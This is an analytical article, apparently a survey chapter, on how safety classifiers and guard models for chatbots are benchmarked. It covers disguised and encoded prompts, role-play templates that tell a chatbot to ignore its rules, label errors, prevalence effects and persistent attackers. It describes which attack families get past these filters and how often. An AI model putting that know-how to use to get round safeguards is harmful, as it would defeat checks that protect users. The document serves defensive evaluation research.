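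A classifier can gain points in this score by reacting to disguise, but it loses none for flagging disguised benign prompts. LLM Guard, for example, caught about 80% of disguised harmful prompts with no false positives, but the false-positive rate comes only from undisguised benign prompts, such as a question about going to the cinema. The team also ran disguised benign prompts, and reports that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard separated harmful from benign poorly, especially when the text was disguised. The team left these prompts out of the score because a disguise makes even an innocent request ambiguous, which is a reasonable concern.

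### Fifteen guard models on altered text

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported false-positive rates on disguised harmless text alongside miss rates. For *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, they took 100 unsafe and 100 safe prompts, applied most of their alterations to both sets and ran the results through 13 guard models and two versions of Mistral 7B, a general model. They made veiled variants only of the unsafe prompts, and wrote them by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning.

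The models missed between 0% and 28% of the plain unsafe prompts, and between 3% and 51% of the veiled ones. Llama Guard 3 8B, the most downloaded of the guard models, missed 1% of the plain prompts and 32% of the veiled ones.

For one kind of character substitution, IBM's four Granite Guardian models each flagged at least 99 of the 100 unsafe prompts, but they also flagged between 92 and 99 of the 100 safe prompts written the same way. They had evidently learned to associate this kind of spelling with harmful content. A test with only harmful variants would have made them look almost perfectly robust.

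Encoded text showed the same problem even more clearly. For one encoding, eleven of the models let all 200 prompts through and two flagged all 200. Those two had perfect recall, although they could not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The results for role-play and similar templates are harder to judge. MD-Judge, an academic guard model, flagged every unsafe request inside these templates, but also 89% of the safe ones. Some templates tell the chatbot to ignore its rules, and a policy could reasonably treat that as a violation whatever the request. Bassani and Sanchez leave open whether the templates are harmful in themselves or the models have memorised them. The label "safe" is therefore less certain for these prompts than for a harmless question with a typo.

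The study's results also depend on whether one counts attempts or prompts. Across 84 templates, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% of the unsafe prompts on average, yet every one of the 100 prompts got through in at least one template. An attacker who tried one template at random would get past the classifier about 10% of the time, while one who could try all 84 would eventually succeed with any of the prompts. If each template had an independent 10% chance of working, at least one of the 84 would work more than 99.9% of the time. A "worst variant" figure therefore depends heavily on how many variants the tester made, and it can't be used to compare test sets with different numbers of variants per item.

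There were only 100 unsafe prompts, all blunt and in English, so Bassani and Sanchez don't treat a good result as evidence of strength, though they do treat a bad one as evidence of weakness.

### Harmless look-alikes

The simplest look-alikes use an alarming word innocently, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. XSTest, a widely used set from 2024, contains many such prompts. Recent guard models handle it fairly well. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.8% on it, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.0%.

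A closer look-alike keeps the subject and vocabulary of a particular harmful item and changes only the writer's intent. *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs each of its harmful subcategories with such text, as a journalist, teacher or security worker might write it. These pairs can contaminate the test set. If a harmful prompt is in the training data and its harmless partner is in the test set, the classifier has already been trained on the topic, and a search for duplicates would miss the overlap because the wording differs. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore keeps each original prompt, its partner, its disguised variants and all their translations on the same side of the split.

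Kang and colleagues used pairs on a larger scale in *Poly-Guard*, where each rule-breaking text has a compliant rewrite on the same subject. The set has more than 100,000 items from eight domains, including social media, finance, law and code generation. About half the items are harmful, and the acceptable half closely resembles them.

The team tested 19 guard models and found that most did well in some domains and badly in others. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, caught 88.3% of harmful items about online communities but 50.3% of those about code. OpenAI's older text-moderation service caught none of the harmful items in finance or law, probably because it was built for a policy on topics such as hate, violence and self-harm and had no category for them. The models tended to miss harmful text more than they flagged harmless text by mistake. On social media, their average precision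 was 70.1% and their average recall 47.9%.

As with Akhi's classifier, the F1 scores need to be compared with that of a rule that flags everything. On an evenly split set, that rule scores 66.7%, while the best of the 19 models scored only 64.0% in the code domain.

The baseline also undermines one of the paper's findings. Kang and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 1B had a higher average F1 than the 8B version (48.5% against 42.3%), and take this as evidence that size alone doesn't make a better guard model. But the 1B model's recall was between 44% and 53% in every domain, and its recall and F1 together imply a precision of 48% to 50%, which is what random guessing would produce. The 8B model had lower recall in several domains, but its flags were more accurate than chance. The paper's other comparison, between two Granite Guardian models, is better evidence, because both performed well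 above chance and the smaller was slightly ahead.

*Poly-Guard* also includes disguised versions of its harmful items. Kang and colleagues disguised only items that the five strongest models had all caught in plain form, so any later miss was due to the disguise. Miss rates on the disguised versions ranged from 19.8% for WildGuard to 92.8% for the larger Granite Guardian model.

### Deciding the label

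A careful labelling process starts with a written policy. At least two annotators apply it to each item without seeing each other's answers, because people tend to accept an answer they have already seen. Someone else then adjudicates any disagreements. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters, people who labelled items blind matched the official label 88% to 90% of the time. When asked instead whether the official label was reasonable, annotators approved 95% of the labels. Agreeing that a label is reasonable is easier than choosing the same label independently, so reporting only the 95% figure makes the labels look more reliable than they are.

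Classifiers also need to be given the policy. BELLS instructed the general models to output 1 for harmful and 0 for benign, without defining either term. The six general models flagged between 3% and 30% of the prompts in the harmful category "expert advice", although most of them flagged over 90% in several other categories. They may have failed to recognise a danger, but it is at least as likely that they applied a different standard of harm from the benchmark's.

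Combining datasets makes this problem worse, because each dataset's labels follow a different policy. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merges 32,460 items from nine sources and maps them all to one set of 15 categories. Several language models then relabel the items, and people settle the remaining cases.

Detailed categories are harder to label correctly than the basic safe or unsafe verdict. In *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of records of AI agents at work, people reviewed every machine-made label. They changed only a few of the verdicts, but among the records that stayed unsafe, they made 165 corrections to the labels for the source of the risk, the type of failure and the resulting harm. Recall for a single category of harm is therefore probably less reliable than overall recall.

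Borderline items have no clearly correct label. A tester can drop them, force a choice or give them their own category. Dropping them makes the test easier than real traffic, and forcing a choice records a disagreement about values as a classifier error. BELLS gives its 330 borderline prompts their own category, leaves them out of the score and uses them only to show how strict each classifier is.

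### A prompt bank labelled by five models

Having experts label thousands of harmful texts is slow and can distress them, so testers increasingly use language models instead. Young and Moody (2026) used no human annotators in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*.

Earlier benchmarks had mixed requests for working malicious software with requests for information about it, and the researchers wanted to separate the two. They began with 17,175 prompts from four public collections and cut these to 3,133, mainly by removing duplicates and, in the largest collection, prompts not phrased as requests for code. Five models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, then labelled each prompt "code" or "knowledge" by majority vote. This produced 1,618 code prompts and 1,515 knowledge prompts. After a final check for length and quality, the main bank contains 1,554 code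 prompts, with 388 knowledge prompts for comparison.

Young and Moody measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the share of pairs of votes that agree and C is the share that would agree by chance, given how often the judges use each label overall. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the whole set κ was 0.876, which by a common convention counts as "almost perfect".

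Kappa can be misleading when nearly every item has the same label. Suppose five judges label 473 prompts and all say "code", apart from two stray votes on different prompts. They agree 99.8% of the time, but chance agreement is just as high, so κ is −0.001. Young and Moody report this value for a source of 473 prompts, and rightly attribute it to a lack of variety in the labels, not to disagreement. For another source, where all five judges called all 320 prompts "code", they report a κ of 1.000, which is only a convention because the formula gives zero divided by zero. CySecBench, the source with the most prompts near the boundary, has a more informative κ of 0.775.

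The overall figure also leaves out 645 prompts, about a fifth of the total, for which at least one judge returned an error or an unusable answer. Google's model accounted for 430 of these failures. If the judges failed more often on difficult prompts, 0.876 is too high. The published breakdown includes a group of 98 prompts, some with only two matching votes, which the three-vote rule should have excluded.

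The judges agreed partly because they had fewer labels to choose from. In a pilot with two more labels, "mixed" and "unclear", they agreed less, mostly because they differed over what counted as mixed. Young and Moody then dropped the extra labels for good reasons, including simpler answers, but judges could still be unsure and no longer had a label for it.

High agreement would be more reassuring if the judges made independent mistakes. If five judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and κ is still 1. Young and Moody chose models from different companies to reduce this risk, but models trained on much of the same internet text can still make the same mistakes. Only a comparison with people could show how often that happens, and Young and Moody acknowledge that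 they don't have one.

The biggest limitation for testing a safety classifier is that the consensus labels confirm what kind of output a prompt requests, but not whether the request is harmful. The judges had to say whether a prompt asked for executable code, and by that definition a request for a harmless sorting program is also "code". The harm classification comes from the four original collections. Young and Moody built the bank to study when chatbots refuse, and it suits that purpose. It could also measure a classifier's recall on requests for malicious code, provided that the prompts in the original collections were correctly identified as harmful. It can't measure false positives because it has no harmless programming requests.

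### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a share e of the items labelled "harmful" are really harmless. The classifier flags a share r of the truly harmful items and a share f of the harmless ones. The correctly labelled items contribute (1 − e)r to measured recall, and the wrongly labelled ones contribute ef, because the test counts a false positive on those items as a success. So

measured recall = (1 − e)r + ef.

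If 10% of the texts labelled harmful are actually harmless (e = 0.10), a classifier with true recall r = 0.95 and false positive rate f = 0.01 has a measured recall of 0.855 + 0.001 = 0.856. It misses one harmful text in 20 but appears to miss about one in seven. Even a perfect classifier would have a measured recall of only 0.90 on this test.

Wrong labels can also reverse a ranking. A second classifier, with a recall of 0.94 and a false-positive rate of 0.20, is worse than the first on both counts. But its measured recall is higher, at 0.846 + 0.020 = 0.866, because the mislabelled items it wrongly flags are counted as correct detections. In this calculation, f should be the false-positive rate on the mislabelled items. These are probably look-alikes that fooled an annotator, so the rate is likely to be higher than on ordinary harmless text.

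Errors among the items labelled "acceptable" raise a good classifier's measured false-positive rate. If a share d of those items are really harmful, the measured rate is (1 − d)f + dr. The gap between measured recall and the measured false-positive rate is then (1 − e − d)(r − f), so mistakes of either kind make a good classifier look less able to tell the two groups apart. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), a study of tests that combine images and text, has a similar result for its own measure: swapping a share ε of labels at random multiplies an expected gap by 1 − 2ε. Both results assume that the label errors are unrelated to how the classifier responds.

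If a plain prompt is mislabelled, its disguised variants get the same wrong label. BELLS averages nearly 13 disguised variants for each harmful prompt, so one labelling mistake could add about a dozen more to the disguised set. A test set with thousands of variants can look large even when its labels come from a few hundred decisions.

Several developers have tried to measure label errors by rereading the items their classifiers got wrong. The HaloGuard team reviewed 1,420 failures on public English benchmarks and judged that 51.5% were errors in the benchmark. The team attributed 77% of the apparent misses to benchmark errors, such as a request for a joke about men that had been labelled harmful, compared with 3% of the apparent false positives. After correcting the labels, the team put its smaller model's miss rate at 3.1% instead of 9.5%.

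Some of those labels do look wrong, but the method can only improve the score. The review never includes harmful texts that both the benchmark and the classifier wrongly labelled safe. The team calls its corrected figures conservative because it left some failures unreviewed, but this overlooks the errors among the apparent successes. The reviewers also applied HaloGuard's own policy, and a classifier trained on that policy will tend to look right when judged by it.

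Other reviews found harmful texts that benchmarks had labelled safe. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three people reread texts that the classifier had flagged as harmful but the benchmark had labelled safe, and changed a label only if all three agreed. The rate of changed labels was 14.67% for BeaverTails and 14.44% for ToxicChat, two public datasets. *GLiGuard* (2026) likewise judged some of its classifier's false positives defensible and concluded that the true false-positive rate was lower than the benchmarks suggested. So one developer found that benchmarks label too much text harmful, two found that they label too much safe, and each correction favoured the developer's own classifier. All three may be partly right, since a benchmark can contain both kinds of error, but each developer mainly checked cases where correcting an error would improve its own classifier's results.

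Label errors matter most for the best classifiers and the hardest test sets. As a classifier makes fewer real mistakes, wrong labels account for a larger share of its measured errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found this in image recognition, where 31% to 37% of the errors of the five most accurate models were on images that reviewers judged mislabelled. Making a test harder by keeping the items that models fail increases the share of wrong labels, because a correct answer is scored as an error when the label is wrong. A safety test set that selects for missed attacks will collect harmless texts labelled "harmful" in the same way.

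A fairer check is to draw a random sample of items, including those the classifier got right, and have people relabel them blind under the benchmark's own policy. The sample has to be fairly large to give a precise estimate. If reviewers find 20 wrong labels among 200 randomly chosen "harmful" items, the estimate of e is 10%, with a 95% margin of about four percentage points either way. With a measured recall of 85.6% and a false-positive rate of 1%, true recall could then be anywhere from about 91% to 99%.

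## What a benchmark score implies about performance in use

A classifier's score on a perfectly labelled test set can still be far from its performance in use, because the score is an average over the texts in that set. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 acceptable items, and it flags 850 of the harmful ones and 10 of the acceptable ones. On this test set, its recall is 85% and its false-positive rate is 1%.

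### When the mix of attacks changes

The harmful items belong to three attack families: plain requests, requests set inside a story, and veiled requests. The classifier catches nearly all the plain requests and fewer than half of the veiled ones. In this example, veiled requests make up a much larger share of real attacks than of the benchmark's harmful items.

| Attack family | Recall | Share of benchmark attacks | Share of attacks in use |
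|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.95 | 60% | 20% |
| Story | 0.80 | 30% | 30% |
| Veiled | 0.40 | 10% | 50% |
| All attacks | | recall 0.85 | recall 0.63 |

To get overall recall R, multiply each family's share of the attacks (w) by the classifier's recall on that family (r), and add the results:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃.

The classifier's overall detection rate is the average of its detection rates for the three kinds of attack, weighted by each kind's share of the attacks. For the benchmark, this is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.85. For the attacks in use, it is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.63. The classifier misses 15% of attacks in the test and 37% in use, although it would treat any given text the same way in both.

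The classifier's recall is 0.55 higher on plain attacks than on veiled ones, so each percentage point of attacks that moves from plain to veiled lowers overall recall by 0.55 points. If the classifier did equally well on every family, the mix wouldn't affect overall recall. The mix can also change which of two classifiers has the higher recall. Compared with this classifier, one that caught 75% of attacks in every family would have recall 10 points lower on the benchmark but 12 points higher in use.

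### Reweighting

A developer who knows what share of the attacks in use belongs to each type can correct the benchmark score by weighting the result for each type by that share. Survey statisticians do the same when they sample several groups separately, and *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) gives the standard formula.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a related correction for chatbots. They multiply the rate at which a chatbot fails to refuse a kind of harmful request by the frequency of such requests in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of a benchmark's self-harm requests and 4.9% of its hateful ones. The corrected estimates are about 1 unrefused self-harm request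 and 7 unrefused hateful requests per 100,000 queries. The hateful figure is about six times the self-harm figure after the correction, compared with about twice on the benchmark.

Reweighting only works if the developer has the right traffic shares. Shares estimated from the attacks that the classifier has caught over-represent the families it is good at catching. In the example, 30% of the caught attacks are plain, 38% are stories and 32% are veiled, even though half of all the attacks are veiled. A developer who reweighted with those shares would predict a recall of 72% instead of 63%.

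Dividing the number of caught attacks in each family by the classifier's recall on that family corrects this distortion. For example, if 500 attacks are veiled and the classifier's recall on veiled attacks is 0.40, it catches 200 of them, and dividing 200 by 0.40 recovers the 500. The method fails for any family the classifier misses entirely, because there are no catches to scale up.

Recall within each family must also be the same in real use as in the test. Developers can't assume this, because classifiers often do worse on datasets that are new to them. The 40% recall for veiled requests comes from invented items, and real attackers may be subtler. If the classifier catches only 25% of real veiled requests, its recall in use is 55.5%, and adjusting the assumed family shares would not reveal the error. Each family also mixes easier and harder texts, so recall within a family depends on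 that mix, just as overall recall depends on the mix of families. Splitting veiled requests into narrower families helps only if the developer knows how common each one is.

### Attacks that no test item represents

Reweighting can't account for families that are missing from the test. Suppose a share u of real attacks belongs to no tested family, and the classifier has recall R on all the others. At worst it misses every untested attack, and at best it catches them all. Its total recall is therefore somewhere between

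(1 − u)R and (1 − u)R + u.

With R = 0.63 and u = 0.2, the range is 50.4% to 70.4%. Its width is always u, so adding more items from the tested families can make the estimate of R more precise but can't narrow the range.

The economist Charles Manski derives the same bound for surveys in which some answers are missing. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he criticises the common assumption that the missing cases resemble the observed ones, which he considers rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. Here, that assumption would replace the range with a single total recall of 63%, because it implies that the classifier catches untested attacks at the same rate as tested ones.

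There is reason to doubt the assumption for attacks. Many families go untested because the developer never thought of them, in which case the developer probably didn't train the classifier on them either. Akhi's classifier caught only 18.2% of encoded attacks when its training data had none. If the classifier in the example caught untested attacks at that rate, its total recall would be 54%, close to the bottom of the range.

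The developer will rarely know u exactly, but a plausible upper limit is enough, because the range for u = 0.2 contains the range for every smaller value. The problem is probably widespread, since 81% of the 210 AI safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed test only for risks that their designers had defined in advance.

### When harmful texts are rare

Precision depends on a different mix, that of harmful and acceptable texts. If π is prevalence, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, then

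precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Precision is the share of all texts that are both harmful and flagged, divided by the sum of that share and the share that are acceptable but flagged. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI systems, uses this formula to report precision at a stated prevalence.

The table applies the formula to a million texts, keeping recall at 85% and the false-positive rate at 1%.

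| Prevalence | Harmful texts flagged | Acceptable texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the benchmark) | 425,000 | 5,000 | 98.8% |
| 5% | 42,500 | 9,500 | 81.7% |
| 1% | 8,500 | 9,900 | 46.2% |
| 0.1% | 850 | 9,990 | 7.8% |
| 0.017% | about 145 | 9,998 | 1.4% |

At a prevalence of one in 1,000, there are 999 acceptable texts for every harmful one. Flagging 1% of the acceptable texts produces about ten false alarms per harmful text, so precision drops to about 8%. F1 includes precision, so it also falls, from 91% on the benchmark to 14% at this prevalence. The last row uses the rate of hateful threats that OpenAI found in its sample of user prompts.

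At a prevalence of one in 1,000, precision depends much more on the false-positive rate than on recall. Replacing the benchmark recall of 85% with the 63% from the traffic mix lowers precision only from 7.8% to 5.9%. To reach 50% precision at 85% recall, the classifier would have to flag no more than about one acceptable text in 1,200.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports measurements of a detector with a false-positive rate of about 36%. Its precision averaged 95.5% in two pools of data where 100% and 82% of the items were of the kind it was meant to detect. In a third pool, where 10.5% were, its precision was 18.3%. The formula gives 17.7% for that pool, which confirms the arithmetic but isn't quite a forecast, because the calculation used the detector's recall in that pool, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

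The benchmark's false-positive rate may also differ from the rate in use, since acceptable texts are a mixture too. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against deceptive interactions, warns that deliberately difficult harmless cases can make a defence look worse than it would be on typical traffic. Suppose half of the 1,000 acceptable items in the invented benchmark are harmless look-alikes, and the classifier wrongly flags nine of these and one of the ordinary texts. Its false-positive rates are then 1.8% on look-alikes and 0.2% on ordinary texts. If look-alikes make up only 1% of the acceptable texts in use, the overall rate falls to about 0.22%, and precision at a prevalence of one in 1,000 rises from 8% to 28%. The 0.22% estimate depends heavily on a single flagged item among 500 ordinary ones, so it could easily be several times too low or too high.

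Prevalence is also uncertain, and *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible rates. It also points out that running checks only at high-stakes moments can raise the prevalence among the texts checked, which raises precision.

Whether a precision of 8% is good enough depends on what the service does with flagged texts. For human reviewers, a queue in which one text in 13 is harmful is a great improvement on traffic in which one in 1,000 is. But if the service automatically refuses every flagged request, it will turn away about 12 legitimate requests for each attack it stops.

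### Near-copies and the margin of error

Even as a description of the benchmark's own kind of text, 85% has a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual standard error for a score s on n independent items:

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n).

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For 850 correct answers out of 1,000, the interval extends about 2.2 percentage points each way, from about 83% to 87%.

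But suppose the developer made the 1,000 harmful items from 50 templates, with 20 variants of each. A classifier that catches one variant will probably catch most of the others from the same template, so the additional variants add little information. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if results within a template are no more alike than results across templates, and 1 if all the variants of a template get the same result.

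Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, give the formula for the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would provide the same amount of evidence:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of items per group. With 20 variants per template and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 items are worth 1,000/10.5, or about 95 independent ones. The margin of error grows from 2.2 points to 7.2, and the interval becomes 78% to 92%.

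The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and a developer can estimate the actual value by comparing results within and between templates. Even a small correlation matters if the groups are large. In a medical example from Killip and colleagues, ρ is just 0.017, but 128 patients of four doctors provide only as much information as 84 independent patients. Miller found standard errors about three times as large as the simple formula gives on a reading test with several questions per passage, and 1.9 times as large on a set of maths problems translated into many languages. Safety test sets that contain translated or disguised versions of each prompt have the same structure, and AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, contains many near-copies.

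Writing more variants hardly helps, because with 50 templates and ρ = 0.5 the effective sample size can never exceed 100. Spreading the same 1,000 items over 200 templates would raise it to about 333.

An effective sample of 95 may also be too small for the interval formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, a result about averages of large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, is 76% to 91%.

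Reweighting can make the score less certain, because it may put the most weight on the families with the fewest items. The 100 veiled items count for a tenth of the benchmark score but half of the reweighted one. If all the items were independent, the reweighted recall of 63% would have a margin of error of about 5 points. If every family had 20 variants per template, with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between variants of the same template, the margin would be about 16 points. That figure is rough, because the veiled items would then come from five templates and carry about as much information as ten independent texts.

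None of these margins accounts for the difference between the benchmark and real traffic. Miller treats test items as random draws from a much larger, imagined population. For a synthetic test set, that population is most naturally what the same writers, templates or model would have produced if they had kept going. Drawing a million more items from it would make the margin tiny, but the classifier would still score about 85% on the benchmark and 63% in use.

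### Attackers who respond to the classifier

The calculations so far use a fixed mix of attacks, but attackers can change their methods when a classifier blocks them. If the first attempts of 1,000 attackers match the benchmark's mix exactly, with 600 plain requests, 300 stories and 100 veiled requests, the classifier stops 850 of them. If each of those 850 attackers then tries once more with a veiled request, the classifier stops 340 and misses 510.

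Over both rounds, the attackers have made 1,850 attempts, 51% of them veiled, and the classifier has caught 64% of all attempts. The benchmark had the right mix until the classifier started blocking people. The mix of attacks therefore depends partly on the classifier, and two services with identical users but different classifiers would receive different attacks. The share of each kind of attack that a developer measured under an old classifier may not hold under its replacement. If the developer improves the replacement's recall on veiled requests, attackers have a reason to switch to another kind of attack, perhaps one that nobody has tested.

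The same example shows why recall is a poor measure of protection against people who keep trying. The classifier caught 64% of the attempts, but 660 of the 1,000 attackers got a harmful request through. If every attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, an attacker would have a 56% chance of succeeding within five attempts and 96% within twenty.

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it or share it, and the classifier will miss it every time. Other requests may be so hard to disguise that attackers fail repeatedly. Average recall over the test items can be 85% in either case, so, as with Bassani and Sanchez's templates, it doesn't guarantee anything about a persistent attacker.

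The lowest recall on any one attack family is a more useful figure for this purpose. If every attacker switched to veiled requests, the example's recall would be 40%, well below the average for either mix. Recall could fall further if attackers found an untested family that the classifier catches even less often, or learned which veiled requests work best.

A tester can also measure persistence directly by counting how many simulated attackers succeed within a set number of attempts. The right number of attempts depends on the service. Retrying is harder on a service that suspends an account after its first flag. An attacker sending veiled requests would have a 60% chance of escaping a flag once but, if the attempts were independent, only a 22% chance of escaping three times in a row.

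### Auditing the texts that got through

A developer with access to traffic can estimate a classifier's recall without a benchmark. People check the flagged texts to count the harmful ones it caught. They also label a random sample of the unflagged texts, and the developer multiplies the harmful share of that sample by the total number of unflagged texts to estimate how many harmful texts it missed. The estimated recall is the number caught divided by the sum of the numbers caught and missed.

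Measuring recall requires looking for harmful texts among those left up, as Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. The European Union's reporting template for online platforms nevertheless includes the recall of automated systems "for automatically removed content", which can't be calculated from removed content alone. Overall accuracy is not a substitute for recall. Wei and colleagues built a simple keyword filter for 1.7 million news comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, mostly because so few comments were toxic, but it caught only a third of the toxic ones.

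Random audits need many labels when harm is rare. Suppose the invented classifier receives a million texts, 1,000 of them harmful, with the traffic mix that gives a recall of 63%. It misses 370 harmful texts, which are about one in 2,700 of the 989,380 unflagged texts. Estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 257,000 labels by Wei and colleagues' method.

A smaller audit may well find nothing. If a share π of the unflagged texts is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen texts include none is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for π gives the upper 95% limit in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a guide for medical researchers:

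π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n unless the sample is small. This approximation is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients and seen no complications.

In the example, an audit of 3,000 unflagged texts has about a one in three chance of finding no harmful ones. Even if it finds none, by the rule of three, up to one unflagged text in 1,000 could be harmful, or about 989 missed texts in total. With 630 caught, recall could be as low as 39%, although the developer might conclude from the audit that the classifier misses almost nothing.

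The rule also applies to classifiers that raise no false alarms in a test. In the BELLS benchmark, LLM Guard flagged none of the 330 plain benign prompts. Its false-positive rate on such prompts could still be as high as 0.9%, nearly the rate that produced 8% precision in the example.

Stratified sampling can reduce the number of labels an audit needs. A second classifier sorts the unflagged texts into groups by how suspicious they look, people label a random sample from each group, and the developer combines the results with the weighted average used for reweighting. Because people assign the final labels, a poor second classifier makes the audit less efficient but doesn't bias it. In a simulation by Wei and colleagues, the best version needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling. On six Reddit forums, the reduction in labels was between 15% and 42%.

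Between 1.5% and 7% of visible comments in those forums were personal attacks, a far higher share than in the example. Halving 257,000 labels would still leave well over 100,000. The saving also depends on the second classifier giving high suspicion scores to the missed attacks. If it also gives veiled requests low scores, they end up in the largest and lowest-scoring group, where they are hardest to find.

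User reports are easier to collect. They can't be used to estimate recall, because people report only some of what they see, but Agarwal and colleagues show that they can set an upper limit on it. If a platform has removed a million harmful posts and later confirms user reports of 140,000 others that it missed, its recall is at most 1,000,000/1,140,000, or 87.7%, because any unreported misses would lower the figure. The limit is valid only if the million includes every harmful post the platform removed by any route, and if the confirmed reports were misses under the same policy. It is less useful for a private chatbot, where usually only the attacker sees a successful attack.

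## How closely test items resemble real attacks

The source of a test's attack texts largely determines whether they are as hard to recognise as real attacks. Every source has a selection rule that includes some attacks and excludes others, even if the tester never wrote it down.

| Source | Attacks that enter | Attacks that are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' invention | What the authors or their language model thought of | What nobody on the team imagined |
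| Paid testers and competitions | Attacks on the tasks the organiser set | Harms outside those tasks |
| Public forums | Attacks that people chose to share | Attacks kept secret, and requests too plain to be worth sharing |
| Conversation logs | Whatever the users of one service typed | Attacks by people who avoid a recorded service |
| Reported evasions | Attacks that beat a filter and that somebody reported | Blocked attacks, and successes that nobody reported |

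### Attacks written for the test

Test items are most often invented. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets on the safety of language models. People, mostly the researchers who published the datasets, wrote 70 of them by hand. Very few contain natural conversations between users and chatbots. Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their text from older ones, so one team's idea of an attack can end up in many tests.

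Authors also choose test items for convenience. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) presents 313 harmful requests, chosen so that anyone with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. This makes a chatbot's answers easy to grade and safe to publish. It also leaves out requests for dangerous information that is hard to find, which may be the ones a filter most needs to stop. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) draws on attacks with technical documentation, typically an academic paper, so it excludes attacks that nobody has written up.

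Paid testers and competition entrants write what the organiser asks for. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), participants in a challenge with nine set tasks mostly combined several disguises in one conversation, most commonly including role-play. The crowdworkers who wrote prompts for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset used far fewer. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used GPT-4 to list the disguises in 500 of their prompts and found an average of 1.77 per prompt. Neither group needed the harmful answers for themselves, and the difference between them probably reflects their instructions more than how real attackers behave.

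### Alarm words and near-copies

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, argue that two of the most widely used sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, don't resemble real attacks. They start from three traits that earlier researchers attribute to attacks: the attacker hides a harmful purpose behind an innocent-looking request, crafts the text to get past filters, and writes something unlike an everyday prompt. They then find that many of the most frequent words and phrases in the two sets are openly alarming, such as "steal", or are about not getting caught. They say that even attackers with minimal skill rarely write like this.

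Near-copies can be found by turning each item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. Identical items have a similarity of 1. At a similarity of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 items were near-identical to another item. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Some of this gap may come from the form of the texts, since AdvBench consists of short commands with similar openings, while each mathematics problem describes a different situation. But HarmBench's standard requests are also short commands, and only 16% of them had a near-copy at 0.85, so form can't explain most of AdvBench's repetition.

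AdvBench contains many near-copies, probably because of how it was made. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced the set, the researchers wrote 50 harmful requests, showed an uncensored language model five of them at a time and asked for ten more. When Golchin and Wetter kept one item from each group of near-copies at a threshold of 0.9, 207 of the 520 items remained. The effective sample size of an AdvBench score is therefore much smaller than 520.

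Golchin and Wetter then reworded the requests to remove the alarm words while keeping the harmful purpose, and chatbots that had refused most of the originals answered most of the new versions. They conclude that the chatbots had been reacting mainly to the alarm words. But the rewording changed more than those words, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from removing them. The experiment also tested whether chatbots refuse, and a separate safety classifier could respond differently to the same rewording.

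The larger gap in the argument is that Golchin and Wetter did not sample any attackers. Their three traits come from work on computer security, fraud and machine learning, some of it decades older than chatbots. If real attackers often write bluntly, a blunt test set is realistic. Near-copies can also be realistic, because attackers copy each other. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) found that many of the jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a chatbot past its safety rules) in its log of real conversations were exact copies of texts circulating online. One appeared 3,903 times. Judging whether the repetition in a test set is unrealistic requires knowing how much real attacks repeat.

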